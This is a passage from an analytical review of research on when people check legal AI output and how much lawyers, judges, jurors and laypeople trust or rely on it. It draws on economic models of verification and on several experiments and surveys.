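*Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026), an analysis of 153 accounts on Reddit by laypeople who had asked a chatbot about a legal problem, found that most didn't mention checking the chatbot's answer. Some of those people may have checked without saying so. A minority compared the answers of several AI models, which takes so little effort that it could be worthwhile even if it catches few errors. But *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) warns that using AI to check AI can create false confidence if both systems fail in the same ways.

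*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) reports that some people check AI output only when a result looks "suspicious", which fails if the only errors are hard to spot. A fabricated citation in the correct format is hard to spot, at least for a reader who doesn't know the case law.

### When somebody else bears the loss

The lawyer in the example bore the whole loss from every accepted error. In practice, much of that loss often falls on a client or a defendant, while the lawyer still bears the full cost of checking. Suppose that, of the loss of 100, the lawyer bears 20 in embarrassment and lost business and the client bears 80. With the 10% tool, the lawyer's gain from checking is now 0.1 × 0.9 × (20 − 2), or 1.62, which is less than the checking cost of 3. The lawyer therefore stops checking and saves 1.38 per output on average, while the client loses an extra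 7.20.

Huang and colleagues model this conflict by giving the worker and the institution separate gains and losses. In their model, an unbiased worker with a perfectly accurate view of the AI may still check its output less than the institution wants.

Penalties can shift the loss back to the lawyer. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers continue to check AI-generated briefs because they would lose more from sanctions, malpractice claims and damage to their reputation than they would save by not checking, though courts keep finding lawyers who didn't check. The penalty also has to grow as the tool becomes more accurate. In the example, a lawyer will check a tool that is wrong 10% of the time only if they personally stand to lose more than about 35 from an error. If the tool is wrong 2% of the time, they must stand to lose more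 than about 169, which exceeds the entire loss from the error.

According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, Bastani and Cachon found that the pay needed to keep reviewers vigilant rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable, because they spend their effort on outputs that are almost always correct.

The person who bears the loss from an error may not be in court to object. In Los Angeles, defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the court had granted default judgment, and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment and 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount. The court had reviewed those cases without the researchers' AI tool, and Worledge and colleagues attribute the errors to the caseload rather than indifference. But a reviewer using AI would also have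 little time to check, and the absent debtor would still bear the loss from any errors missed.

Jurors have no financial stake in the verdict, and no client will sue them for a mistake. A juror who checks an AI's answer probably does so from a sense of duty.

### Three kinds of check

So far d has been a single number, but a lawyer may be much better at some checks than at others. Users of legal AI need to check at least three things: whether a cited source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether a stated probability is right.

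The first check, looking up a case name, is usually easy, and it depends more on access to a good collection of case law than on legal training. A litigant with a free database may do it nearly as well as a lawyer, but a juror who obeys the ban on outside research can't do it at all.

Legal knowledge matters most when checking whether a source supports a claim. The reader has to find the relevant passage, work out what the court decided and notice if the decision doesn't apply. This is also difficult for software. Of the citation errors tested in *Who Checks the Citations?*, misrepresented content was the hardest for every system to detect.

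Finding an error also doesn't necessarily tell the user the right answer. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) illustrates this with mazes, where a route through a wall is clearly wrong but there may be another way out. Similarly, a lawyer who finds that a case is fabricated doesn't yet know whether the legal claim is false. A real case might support the claim, and finding one could take far more than the 2 units allowed for r in the example.

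A single case can't show whether a probability is right. Suppose a judge learns that 20% of defendants with a certain risk score miss court. The judge releases one of them, who turns up. That outcome is likely if the 20% figure is correct, but it would also be likely if the true figure were 5% or 40%. The judge can check that the clerk added up the score correctly, but legal knowledge won't show whether 20% was right for this person.

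Even a few dozen cases don't help much. If the true figure is 20% and the judge releases 25 such defendants, the number who miss court will be between two and nine (8% to 36%) about 95% of the time. A true figure of 10% or 30% could easily produce a number in that range. With 400 defendants, the range narrows to roughly 64 to 96 (16% to 24%), and a court could tell 20% from 30%. But the records cover only the people whom judges chose to release.

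Fok and Weld argue that explaining an AI's answer improves decisions only if the explanation helps the user verify the answer, and that most explanations only describe how the AI arrived at it. They list 29 results from earlier experiments. In five, the explanation allowed verification, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not. In the remaining three, it is unclear whether the explanation helped, because people did just as well when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. The 21 unsuccessful cases include pretrial detention and several attempts to predict reoffending.

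Fok and Weld also criticise the usual definition of appropriate reliance, because it depends on how each case turns out. They ask whether it was inappropriate to see the best doctor in the world if the patient was then unlucky. They instead define reliance as appropriate if the AI can be *expected* to do better than the person would alone. This definition is more sensible for judging the use of a risk score, but it requires a track record, and an individual judge usually doesn't have enough cases to build one.

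### Does checking use up the time that AI saves?

Lawyers' professional duties prevent them from relying on the formula alone to decide when to stop checking. Yuvaraj (2025) argues in *The Verification-Value Paradox* that duties such as honesty and not misleading the court require lawyers to verify AI output manually. A tool's value to them is the efficiency it adds minus the cost of verification. Yuvaraj expects the need to verify to rise with efficiency, which often leaves a negligible net value. On this account, the lawyer in the example, who stops checking at an error rate of 2%, would have to continue and may wonder whether the tool is worth using.

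In a commentary for the public, *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), Yuvaraj presents the verification-value paradox as a hypothesis. Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) objects that the paradox lacks new empirical evidence. Some evidence now contradicts it, at least for one task. In a trial by Worledge and colleagues, law students who reviewed default judgments with an AI that cited its sources were more accurate and 25.9% faster than those without it.

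The paradox is most convincing for errors of omission, because checking for a missing case means redoing the research, so the tool saves no work on that part. It is much less convincing for tasks such as finding a payment date in a long file, where the user can check the answer by reading one highlighted line. Williams suggests splitting up the task and using AI only for the parts where a lawyer can verify the output and the tool's reliability is known.

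Yuvaraj expects the cost of verification to keep pace because the more people trust AI, the more clients lose from its mistakes. In the formula, this means that L rises as p falls. That could happen, but the two changes would not necessarily cancel out.

### Trusting what one cannot check

The main objection to making trust depend on checking is that people routinely trust experts they can't check. Patients can't verify a diagnosis, and drivers don't test a bridge before they cross it, yet their trust seems reasonable. It isn't obvious why legal AI should have to meet a higher standard than doctors and engineers do.

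Patients and drivers can trust what they can't question because other people check it for them. Medical schools fail weak students, regulators license doctors and can revoke those licences, and patients can sue. Engineers follow building codes, and inspectors examine their work. These institutions make errors rarer and give the public reason to believe that errors are rare. The objection therefore succeeds against a strict version of the black box rationale, since it can be reasonable to trust something one can't question. But this kind of trust requires institutions that check the tool in question. The bar exam, for example, tests lawyers and provides no evidence about the software they use.

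For legal AI, these institutions are still weak. Williams found that the New York courts' rules and guidance repeatedly call for error rates and independent tests. That evidence is missing, and the courts and bar associations prescribe training, checklists and human review in its place. Approval by the court system's technology division means that a tool is technologically safe to use, not that it is suitable for any particular task. Test results also go out of date because developers change their models, sometimes without changing the name.

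Relying on human review brings back the original problem, because reviewers have the same reasons as anyone else to stop checking. In a related point about European law, Gultekin-Várkonyi (2026) argues in *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* that guarantees of human oversight may remain largely formal without effective ways to scrutinise AI output.

Better institutions could test these tools in ways that individual users can't. A bar association could run the 87 audits from the example once and publish the result for every lawyer, though it would have to repeat them for each new version and each kind of task. Collective testing is the only real option for risk scores, because a judge with one defendant can't compare thousands of forecasts with what happened, as a court system can.

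A court could also test a research tool before giving it to jurors. If the tool was wrong 2% of the time, jurors who accepted every answer would let through no more errors than the lawyer who had stopped checking. The test would have to use the kinds of questions jurors ask, because a tool that does well on lawyers' questions might do worse on theirs.

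## Do laypeople trust legal AI more than lawyers and judges do?

The evidence doesn't show that laypeople trust legal AI more than legal professionals do, or the reverse. Czech lawyers and law students rated a document lower when they believed an AI had written it. Laypeople in Britain felt more confident acting on a chatbot's legal advice than on a lawyer's, but they didn't know which advice came from the chatbot. Among people who did know, the chatbot had no significant advantage.

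Nobody seems to have published a study that gives jurors and lawyers the same AI output and measures how much each group trusts it. The closest study is an experiment on police work in which retired officers and members of the public did the same task.

### Police officers and the public

Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, studied predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crimes are likely to happen. They recruited 12 people who had retired from the Dutch police in the previous five years and 180 people with no police experience. In each of eight rounds, participants read investigation notes, chose one of four hotspots to patrol, saw which hotspot a simulated AI had chosen and made a final decision. Some participants saw only the AI's choice, while others also saw an explanation in text,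 pictures or both.

In each round, participants rated their trust on a scale from -100 to +100. Officers who saw text and pictures together averaged 61, and the other officers averaged 41. That gap is weak evidence because the 12 officers were split across four versions, with about three in each. Among the laypeople, the type of explanation made no significant difference to trust.

Mehrotra and colleagues don't give the laypeople's average on this scale, but they asked both groups about trust beforehand. The officers rated their trust in predictive policing at 7.2 out of 10, while the laypeople rated their trust in AI systems at 4.3. If anything, the experts were more trusting. However, the two questions weren't quite the same, and the groups differed in age as well as expertise. The officers were all between 65 and 70, and nearly three quarters of the laypeople were under 35.

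The officers picked the right hotspot in about four of the eight rounds, and the laypeople in about three. Both groups would have done better on average by ignoring the AI and always following the notes, because the researchers had set the AI to be right in four rounds and the notes to be right in five.

The notes told participants how long they had supposedly worked in the area. Participants could have done even better by following the notes when this experience was long and the AI when it was not. That would have produced six right answers, because the notes were right in all four rounds with long experience, while in the other four the notes were right once and the AI twice. Participants got no feedback until the end, so they had no chance to learn this. No type of explanation helped either group to follow the AI when it was right and reject it when it was wrong.

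Officers and laypeople did describe their decisions differently. Mehrotra and colleagues found that 75% of the officers showed an analytical approach in their written comments, while 42% of the laypeople mostly just followed the AI. Twelve laypeople said that when an explanation was hard to follow, they accepted the AI's answer because working out whether it was right was too much work. The effort of checking affects people without expertise most.

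This seems to give limited support to P191, the respondent who trusted lawyers to question an AI's output. The officers' more careful approach gained them only about one extra right answer in eight, and they still did no better than the AI alone. The design also removed most of what makes an expert useful. Both groups read the same fictional notes, and the researchers had set the right answers, so the officers couldn't use real police experience to catch a mistake, whereas a lawyer can look up a doubtful citation.

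### Laypeople with advice from a chatbot or a lawyer

For *Objection Overruled!* (2024), Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues wrote 18 questions about traffic, planning and property law, inspired by real posts on a British legal advice forum. Three lawyers answered the questions in their own fields. ChatGPT answered the same questions using GPT-4o, a 2024 model now several generations old. Participants read nine answers by lawyers and nine by the chatbot, and rated how confident they would feel acting on each one, from 1 to 9.

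In the first experiment, half of the 100 participants knew who had written each answer. In the second, with 78 new people, nobody did.

| | Chatbot's advice | Lawyers' advice | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, source hidden | 7.23 | 6.74 | 0.55 |
| First experiment, source shown | 7.42 | 7.30 | 0.15 (not significant) |
| Second experiment, source hidden | 7.08 | 6.82 | 0.37 |

The effect size here is the average difference between a person's two ratings, divided by how much that difference varies from person to person. If the differences follow a bell curve, 0.55 means about 71% of people rated the chatbot's advice higher overall, and 0.37 means about 64% did.

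People who knew the source rated the lawyers' advice about half a point higher than those who didn't (7.30 against 6.74), and the chatbot's advice only slightly higher (7.42 against 7.23). The "lawyer" label therefore seems to have narrowed the chatbot's lead. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that people may have felt they ought to trust a lawyer. But the evidence that showing the source changed the gap is weak. It only just reached statistical significance, and the researchers' second method of analysis rated it as barely better than no evidence.

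When the source was hidden, participants were judging an anonymous paragraph, not expressing trust in AI. A third experiment, with 110 people, tested whether they could have guessed the author. Given one answer from a lawyer and one from AI, they would have rated the lawyer's as more likely to be written by a lawyer 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Schneiders and colleagues think people may have preferred the chatbot's answers because they mistook complexity for quality. Its answers were harder to read than the lawyers', though shorter, at 124 words on average against 170. A simpler possible explanation is that three of the chatbot's 18 answers opened with phrases such as "As a lawyer", which the researchers removed only for the third experiment. In the first two, some people had no other clue to who wrote the answers, so these phrases may have led them to think a lawyer had.

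Nobody checked whether the advice was correct, so the experiments can't show whether this confidence was a mistake. One example suggests it might have been, because both answers sound plausible to someone who doesn't know the statute. A person asked about their father's ticket under section 5(1)(a) of the "Road Traffic Offenses law". The lawyer worked out that this was probably the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984 and explained what section 5 of that Act prohibits. The chatbot repeated the wrong name and described an offence of unnecessary obstruction.

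### What the public says now

In more recent surveys, people are told that they are judging AI. Solicitors Journal's *One in three would choose robot lawyers* reports a 2025 poll of 4,152 people in the UK and the US, in which 69% trusted a traditional lawyer most, 27% a lawyer who uses AI, and 4% AI alone. Respondents wanted an average discount of 57% before they would consider an AI lawyer. The poll came from Robin AI, which sells legal AI and so had an interest in showing demand for lawyers who use it, but most respondents still preferred a traditional lawyer. This matches the experiment by Fine and colleagues, in which a judge who combined AI with expertise scored below a judge who used expertise alone.

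Kieslich and colleagues found more favorable views among 488 Germans in June 2025. Participants read a story about a landlord and a tenant who both consult AI about their dispute. The two fail to agree and go to court, where another AI settles the dispute without a human judge. Participants then rated, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed that the benefits of using AI outweighed the risks. The average was 3.29 for legal advice and 3.28 for settling the dispute.

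Both averages are slightly above the midpoint, and the sample is large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. People accepted an AI in place of a judge as readily as an AI adviser, which is surprising because other German surveys found deep unease about AI that decides legal cases. This may be because the story involved a rent dispute, where money is at stake rather than somebody's liberty. The wording may also have raised acceptance, because people tend to agree with survey statements.

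The same participants gave AI an average of 2.92 out of 5 when asked whether its recommendations are trustworthy, fair and unbiased. So a person can think legal AI is worth having without trusting it much. For many litigants, the realistic alternative is no advice. The main benefits of AI advice that respondents mentioned were help with procedure, saved time and lower cost. Their most common worry was that the AI would make errors. The second most common was poor or outdated information when AI gives advice, and the lack of a human element when it settles disputes.

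Belief that AI is fair was the strongest predictor of accepting the risks. Belief that the German legal system is fair made no significant difference. Neither did how much people thought they knew about AI or how often they used it, which is evidence against the idea that familiarity with AI makes people warier. Together, the predictors explained only about 11% of the variation between people.

### Lawyers and a document labelled "AI-generated"

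Harasta, Novotná and Savelka (2024), in *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI*, had 33 lawyers and 42 law students in Czechia rate two short documents from 1 to 5. In each document, a debtor acknowledges a debt. People had written both, but one was labeled "AI-generated" and the other "human-crafted". One document was slightly longer than the other, and the researchers swapped the labels for about half of the participants.

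| | Labelled human | Labelled AI | Preferred human label | Preferred AI label | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, lawyers | 4.55 | 4.24 | 14 | 5 | 14 |
| Correctness, students | 4.81 | 4.19 | 21 | 2 | 19 |
| Language, lawyers | 4.33 | 3.88 | 18 | 4 | 11 |
| Language, students | 4.71 | 4.05 | 25 | 2 | 15 |

Across both groups, the AI label lowered the average rating by 0.48 points for correctness and 0.58 for language. Both effects are very unlikely to be due to chance. The label could also outweigh a real difference between the documents. When the longer document carried the human label, 26 of 39 people rated it more correct than the brief one, and nobody rated the brief one more correct. When the labels were swapped, only 7 of 36 people rated the longer document more correct, and 9 rated the brief one more correct.

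The label seems to have influenced the students more than the lawyers. Students rated a document 0.62 points lower on correctness when it had the label, and lawyers rated it 0.31 points lower. The difference isn't statistically significant, though with so few participants only a large one would have been. Still, these results don't suggest that people with more legal experience are more suspicious of AI.

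Labels shifted opinion in the lawyers' favour among both the British laypeople and the Czech professionals. Among the British laypeople, the chatbot led by 0.49 points without labels and by 0.12 with them, a shift of 0.37 points, or about 5% of the range of the 9-point scale. The Czech shift in correctness ratings was about 12% of the 5-point scale. The questions differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that professionals may react more strongly than laypeople to the same cue.

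The Czech participants rated the documents in early 2024, with the chatbots of that time in mind. Even then, 93% of them thought AI would be able to generate such documents without human help.

### Judges and lawyers in recent surveys

The best recent evidence on judges is a survey by Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), which Williams cites. It started from a random sample, whereas most surveys of lawyers and judges rely on volunteers. According to LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026), the researchers contacted 502 American federal judges in late 2025, and 112 replied. More than 60% of those who replied had used AI in their judicial work. Bloomberg Government's *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds* (2026) reports that only 22.4% used it weekly or daily and over a third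 had never used any of the tools in the survey. The most common use was legal research.

Reed Smith's *Live from Judicial Orbit* points out that the sample gives a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. Only six of the judges in the sample sat on appeal courts. A bigger problem is that nearly four in five of the 502 judges didn't reply, and those with strong views on AI, for or against, may have been more likely to do so. If 60% of the judges who replied use AI but only 30% of the others do, the true figure for all of them is about 37%.

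These figures measure use, not trust. Reed Smith reports that the judges who permit AI still require independent verification of its output. Judges whom the National Center for State Courts had identified as early adopters told it that they all used generative AI, mostly for administrative work such as planning events and drafting speeches, but insisted that it should only speed up certain tasks (Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks*).

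Use may be more common among other legal professionals. Swoopes, Gu and Glassman (2025) interviewed 22 of them in several countries for *Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing*, and 20 already used commercial AI assistants. The researchers recruited them through their own professional networks, so the figure is weak evidence about lawyers in general. Schneiders and colleagues cite an earlier survey of the public in which 45% said they were likely to ask a chatbot for legal advice in future. The share ranged from 25% for civil disputes to 58% for tenancy law. None of these numbers is evidence that legal professionals avoid AI while the public embraces it.

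Legal training may affect what people worry about more than how much they worry. In *Legal Affiliates' Views on Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Kleanthous and Kasinidou (2025) asked 150 law students and young legal professionals about automated decisions on insurance, airline seats and loans. Participants often defined a fair algorithm as one that doesn't discriminate, and they tended to blame unfairness on the company that owned or used the system. In earlier work by the same researchers, most software developers blamed their own teams. The Germans in Kieslich and colleagues' survey talked first about errors. A lawyer and a layperson could therefore report the same low trust in a sentencing tool for different reasons, the lawyer because it might discriminate and the layperson because it might make mistakes.

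### Professionals say one thing and do another

*Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals' Trust in Algorithms* (Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues, 2025) measured both what professionals say about AI and how much they use its advice. It surveyed 1,019 Americans with experience in policing or law, including paralegals, lawyers and judges. Respondents made decisions about specific cases with advice from an algorithm or a person, then wrote how they felt about the technology.

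In writing, they were sceptical. In their decisions, they usually gave the algorithm at least as much weight as a human adviser:

- When forecasting whether somebody would offend again, they used an algorithm's advice more than advice from their peers or from an experienced judge.
- When deciding whether to issue a warrant based on a face match, they relied on an algorithm more than on eyewitnesses or anonymous informants.
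- When choosing a sentence, they gave an algorithm about as much weight as a judge, but less than a prosecutor or an experienced probation officer.

Respondents were least familiar with sentencing algorithms, which may help explain the third result. People may be more willing to use a kind of tool that is already part of their work. They may also think that sentencing requires judging what somebody deserves, and that a probation officer who has met the defendant can help with that.

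Kennedy and colleagues finished collecting answers on 12 November 2022, less than three weeks before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Their results are about algorithms that make forecasts or match faces, and professionals may treat a chatbot differently. They cite a 2023 survey of law firms in which 82% of respondents thought generative AI could readily be applied to legal work, but only 51% thought it should be.

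The comparison with laypeople depends on whether trust is measured by what professionals say or by what they do. These professionals would look distrustful in a survey that asked only for opinions, but comfortable with algorithms in an experiment that recorded only decisions. The laypeople in the British experiments said how confident they would feel acting on advice about somebody else's problem, but they never acted on it, so their answers are not quite comparable with either measure.

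### Why the studies are hard to compare

| | Who took part | What they judged | What they knew about the source | What was measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mehrotra and colleagues | 12 retired officers, 180 laypeople | An AI's choice of area to patrol | It was an AI | Trust and decisions |
| Schneiders and colleagues, first two experiments | 178 laypeople | Legal advice | 50 knew, 128 didn't | Confidence in acting on it |
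| Kieslich and colleagues | 488 laypeople | AI in an imagined rent dispute | It was an AI | Opinion of benefits and risks |
| Harasta and colleagues | 33 lawyers, 42 law students | A one-page document | Labels, one of them false | Ratings of quality |
| Jaitley and colleagues | 112 judges | Their own work | They chose the tool | Reported use |
| Kennedy and colleagues | 1,019 police and legal professionals | Advice on specific cases | Algorithm or person | Decisions and opinions |

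The laypeople and the lawyers differ on almost every characteristic compared, so any of these could explain a difference in their answers. A layperson with a legal problem wants to know what to do, and a clear paragraph may be a great relief. A lawyer who rates a document is judging the kind of work lawyers do for a living. Harasta and colleagues suspect that their participants compared the document with the one they would have drafted themselves.

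Lawyers also have a personal interest in whether people trust legal AI, because clients have less reason to pay a lawyer for a document that software can draft. Kennedy and colleagues note that police officers and paralegals may see algorithms as a threat to their role as a source of advice. This could make professionals more critical of AI when they give opinions about it, even though saving time encourages them to use it.

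The table includes no jurors, and the laypeople in it are poor substitutes for them. A litigant chooses to ask a chatbot and can ignore the answer, but a juror would receive court-approved output about a stranger's case and discuss it with other jurors. The court's approval might raise trust a lot. Experiments with mock jurors have started to test how laypeople use AI advice in criminal cases, but they don't have lawyers do the same task for comparison.

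### Do professionals know more about errors, or do they discount all advice?

When professionals are cautious about AI, the two common explanations are that they know how these systems fail and that experts prefer their own judgement and discount anyone else's advice, whether from a machine or a colleague. The difference matters for P191's argument because caution based on knowledge should help a lawyer catch wrong answers, while a habit of discounting advice would lead the lawyer to reject right answers too.

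The Czech results don't fit the explanation that participants distrusted AI because they knew about its errors. In early 2024, chatbots were notorious for inventing facts and sources, but their prose was fluent. Yet the participants complained about wording, structure, clarity and missing detail, and the same text drew more of these complaints when it carried the AI label. Nobody criticised either document for failing to meet the legal requirements, which participants could check against a section of the Czech Civil Code. The lawyers were also no more suspicious than the students, as they should have been if knowledge of errors explained the distrust.

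The participants' distrust can reasonably be defended, since somebody who knows that AI documents often contain hidden errors should trust one less until they have checked it. But these participants had time to check, as the documents fitted on a single page and everybody had at least ten minutes for the survey. They checked the point that decided whether the document worked and were satisfied. The label lowered their ratings mostly where there was no clear standard to check against. This suggests that making output checkable can limit the effect of readers' prejudice as well as help them catch errors.

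A general habit of discounting advice doesn't explain the results either. With such a habit, the source would make no difference, but the Czech participants marked down only the AI label. In Kennedy and colleagues' forecasting task, professionals gave more weight to the algorithm than to people. They could still discount all advice more than laypeople do, and the study can't rule this out because it had no lay group.

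The forecasting result could even have arisen because the professionals had noticed how often their colleagues' forecasts are wrong. Kennedy and colleagues cite research suggesting that algorithms may outperform judges, who are inconsistent. In that case, giving more weight to the algorithm would be a sensible response to weak human advice.

The retired officers' responses provide a little evidence for the second explanation. Half of them wrote that they followed their own reasoning first and then looked at the AI's recommendation, and Mehrotra and colleagues concluded that the officers used the AI to confirm their professional judgement. But the experiment required everyone to choose a hotspot before seeing the AI's choice, so the officers had little alternative to reasoning first. Some laypeople also trusted the AI more when it agreed with them.

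A third explanation is that professionals are accountable for the result, and this fits the surveys of judges better than the other two. A judge who signs an order or a lawyer who files a brief is blamed for an invented case in it, whatever its source. They can use AI regularly, think it works well and still insist on verification. In the earlier formula, the loss from an accepted error (L) is higher for them than for somebody reading advice in an experiment. That would make them say cautious things about AI even if they knew no more about its errors than anyone else. The rules judges set for their staff are consistent with this explanation.

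## What do jurors and other lay decision-makers do with AI advice?

In the few experiments that compared AI advice with human advice, laypeople deciding criminal cases gave both about the same weight. These results don't show that they used the AI's advice well. Most of the experiments used cases with no right answer, and participants had little or no way to check the advice. Jurors in a real trial have better ways to test technical evidence, but they need lawyers, witnesses and other jurors to do it.

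### When a judge and an AI disagree

*Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials* (Watamura, Liu and Ioku, 2025) reports two online experiments run in Japan in December 2023, with 1,735 and 1,731 participants. The researchers registered their hypothesis and methods in advance. Each participant imagined being a juror, read a short murder case and chose a sentence on a scale from 1 (suspended) to 8 (prison).

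In the first experiment, participants read about a woman who had strangled her husband in his sleep. Some read that he had regularly abused her, and the others read that he was chronically ill and she was fed up with him. The second experiment used a case in which an unemployed man had killed his mother. In one version she had terminal cancer and wanted to die, and in the other he resented the pressure to move out of the house.

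Before deciding, participants learned what a veteran judge and an AI trained on a large amount of case law recommended. Both had the same information about the defendant. For half of the participants, the judge recommended prison and the AI a suspended sentence. For the other half, the recommendations were reversed. Watamura and colleagues expected people to side with the judge when there were mitigating circumstances, because weighing those seems to require human understanding.

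The participants showed no clear preference for either adviser. They gave lighter sentences when there were mitigating circumstances, averaging 3.43 points against 5.20 in the first experiment and 3.64 against 5.98 in the second. Swapping the two recommendations made no significant difference. The published test statistics imply that the swap changed the average sentence by about 0.05 points in the first experiment and 0.2 in the second, compared with about two points for mitigating circumstances. The experiments would probably have detected a difference of 0.4 points, so a strong preference for one adviser is unlikely, but a slight one is possible.

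These figures exclude about half of each sample. Watamura and colleagues asked participants three factual questions about the story, such as whether the woman had used a knife, and dropped anyone who got one wrong. This removed 948 people from the first experiment and 871 from the second. The remaining participants had read the case carefully, as one hopes a juror would. But someone who has followed the details needs an adviser less, so the results may understate how much a tired or confused juror would rely on one.

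It's also unclear whether the advice had any effect at all. Suppose the judge's recommendation moves the sentence J points in the direction the judge wants, and the AI's moves it A points in the opposite direction. When the judge recommends prison, the sentence changes by J − A. When the AI recommends prison, it changes by A − J. The gap between the two groups is therefore

2(J − A)

This would be zero if the two advisers were equally influential, but also if participants ignored both, or if half always followed the judge and half always followed the AI. A group with only one adviser would have shown whether the advice mattered.

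There is some evidence that AI advice can influence jurors. Watamura and colleagues describe an experiment by Hayashi and colleagues about a robbery that ended in a killing. Participants acting as jurors followed sentencing requests from both human experts and an AI, but gave the human experts more weight when a heavier sentence was at issue.

### Why equal weight isn't appropriate reliance

Watamura and colleagues suggest that jurors may decide better if they consider the judge and the AI equally. Whether they do depends on how good each adviser is. Suppose there is a right answer, the judge finds it 80% of the time and the AI 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. When the two disagree, a juror who always sides with the judge will be right about 73% of the time, while one who sides with each adviser equally often will be right only half the time. If the AI is the better adviser,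 the juror should side with the AI instead.

The Japanese experiments couldn't measure whether participants relied on advice appropriately, because no sentence was designated as correct. Participants also couldn't have worked out which adviser was better, because they knew that the judge was experienced and that the AI had learned from many cases, but not how often either was wrong.

Neither adviser gave reasons. The participants were given only the word "prison" or "suspended", which they could compare with their own opinion of the case. If the AI had explained that it recommended prison because similar offenders had gone to prison, a lay judge could have asked whether those cases were really similar. The black box rationale predicts distrust of both advisers here, and the results are consistent with that.

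### Persuasion without trust

In two studies from *Dissociated Responses to AI* (Aydin and Malle, 2024), the advisers did give reasons. In the first, 196 people read about a prisoner's request for parole and a defendant's insanity plea. The researchers had chosen these two cases from six because people in a pretest were almost evenly divided on them. Participants rated their support for granting parole or accepting the plea from 0 to 100, read an argument for one side, and rated their support again. Everyone who read an argument for a given side saw the same text, but some thought it came from a "legal advisor" and others from an "AI legal advisor".

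Arguments from an AI or a human changed people's opinions a little. In the parole case, an argument in favour raised support by 5.1 points and an argument against lowered it by 8.9. In the insanity case, the corresponding changes were 8.8 and 7.3 points. The AI's arguments changed opinions about as much as the human's, although in the insanity case the evidence that their effects were equal was inconclusive.

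In the second study, 211 people each read about one case and heard from both advisers, who argued for opposite sides. This gave participants a chance to favour the human, but again the AI was about as persuasive. What they thought of the two advisers was a different matter:

| Average rating | AI adviser | Human adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Approval, parole case, first study (0 to 100) | 54.1 | 62.0 |
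| Approval, insanity case, first study (0 to 100) | 49.1 | 59.0 |
| Approval, parole case, second study (0 to 100) | 50.6 | 62.1 |
| Approval, insanity case, second study (0 to 100) | 45.4 | 68.7 |
| Trust in competence and reliability, second study (0 to 5) | 3.14 | 3.47 |
| Trust in integrity and goodwill, second study (0 to 5) | 2.54 | 3.48 |

The AI received lower approval than the human in every comparison, and only the gap in the top row could easily be due to chance. People rated the AI almost as competent as the human but much less morally trustworthy, and this lower moral trust accounted for the lower approval.

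People's trust in an adviser, including an AI, was almost unrelated to how much its argument changed their minds. Kennedy and colleagues found a similar gap between opinions and behaviour among police and legal professionals. A court would therefore learn little about an AI adviser's influence on jurors by asking whether they trusted it.

The participants were arguably right, because an argument is equally good whoever makes it, and a reader who can judge the argument doesn't need to know its source. The source matters when the argument includes something the reader can't judge, such as a claim that the state's highest court has accepted this defence before. A human lawyer who invents such a case risks their career, so the lawyer's word is some evidence that the case exists. Aydin and Malle used only reasonable arguments and didn't plant any errors, so they couldn't test whether people become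 more careful with an AI's factual claims. They note that an AI might lose more influence than a human if its arguments were weak.

### What people learn over many cases

People can't learn how good an adviser is from a single case. In *Understanding Trust and Reliance Development in AI Advice*, Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024) studied trust and reliance over a series of cases, using an experiment they first described in *It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid* (2023). Participants estimated jail terms for 20 criminal cases, each time first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI. Each participant had either a highly accurate model or a poor one, with either human-like or abstract explanations.

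Kahr and colleagues report that people trusted and relied on the accurate model more, and that their trust in it grew over the 20 cases. Human-like explanations increased reliance only when the model was accurate. A repeat of the experiment gave similar results. With enough experience, people could apparently tell an accurate model from an inaccurate one, even without a reputation or qualification to go on.

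An older experiment suggests that feedback doesn't always help. Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019), in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, recruited Americans who had reported serving on a jury, although only about three quarters confirmed this when asked again. Participants read short descriptions of 50 real defendants in Florida and predicted whether each would commit another crime within two years. After each prediction, they saw the forecast of a simple statistical tool and could change their answer. They knew the tool was right for 68% of defendants.

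The 103 people in the first study were right 60.2% of the time without the tool and 61.6% with it. If they had always followed it, they would have been right 68% of the time. They changed their answer in only 390 of 5,150 predictions, usually towards the tool's forecast. They were more willing to follow a forecast that the defendant would not reoffend than one that the defendant would.

In a second study, participants learned after every case whether the defendant had in fact reoffended. This made no detectable difference to how much they used the tool, even when the researchers arranged the cases so that its early forecasts were mostly right or mostly wrong. Each version had only 20 participants, so the study could have missed a small effect. In a third study, paying people for correct predictions didn't make them use the tool more either, but paying them to follow it did. A larger bonus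 did help in the maze experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues, but people there could check the answer by tracing the route, and people forecasting reoffending have no similar way to check.

The feedback may have failed because it was less informative than it seems. Before they saw the forecast, participants disagreed with the tool in roughly 14 of the 50 cases (about 28%). Given the two accuracy rates, the tool would typically be right in about nine of those and the participant in five. But if the two were equally accurate, the tool would still be right in at least nine of the 14 about one time in five. So even after 50 cases with immediate feedback, a sensible participant could doubt that the tool was any better. Kahr and colleagues compared a good model with a bad one, and a jail term can be slightly or wildly wrong, so their participants may have learned more from each case.

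Jurors get much less information than this. They normally decide one case, and nobody tells them later whether the defendant committed the crime, often because nobody knows for sure. A court could tell them how often the AI had been right in the past, as Grgić-Hlača and colleagues did with their participants. But in that study, people who knew the rate still used the tool less than they should have.

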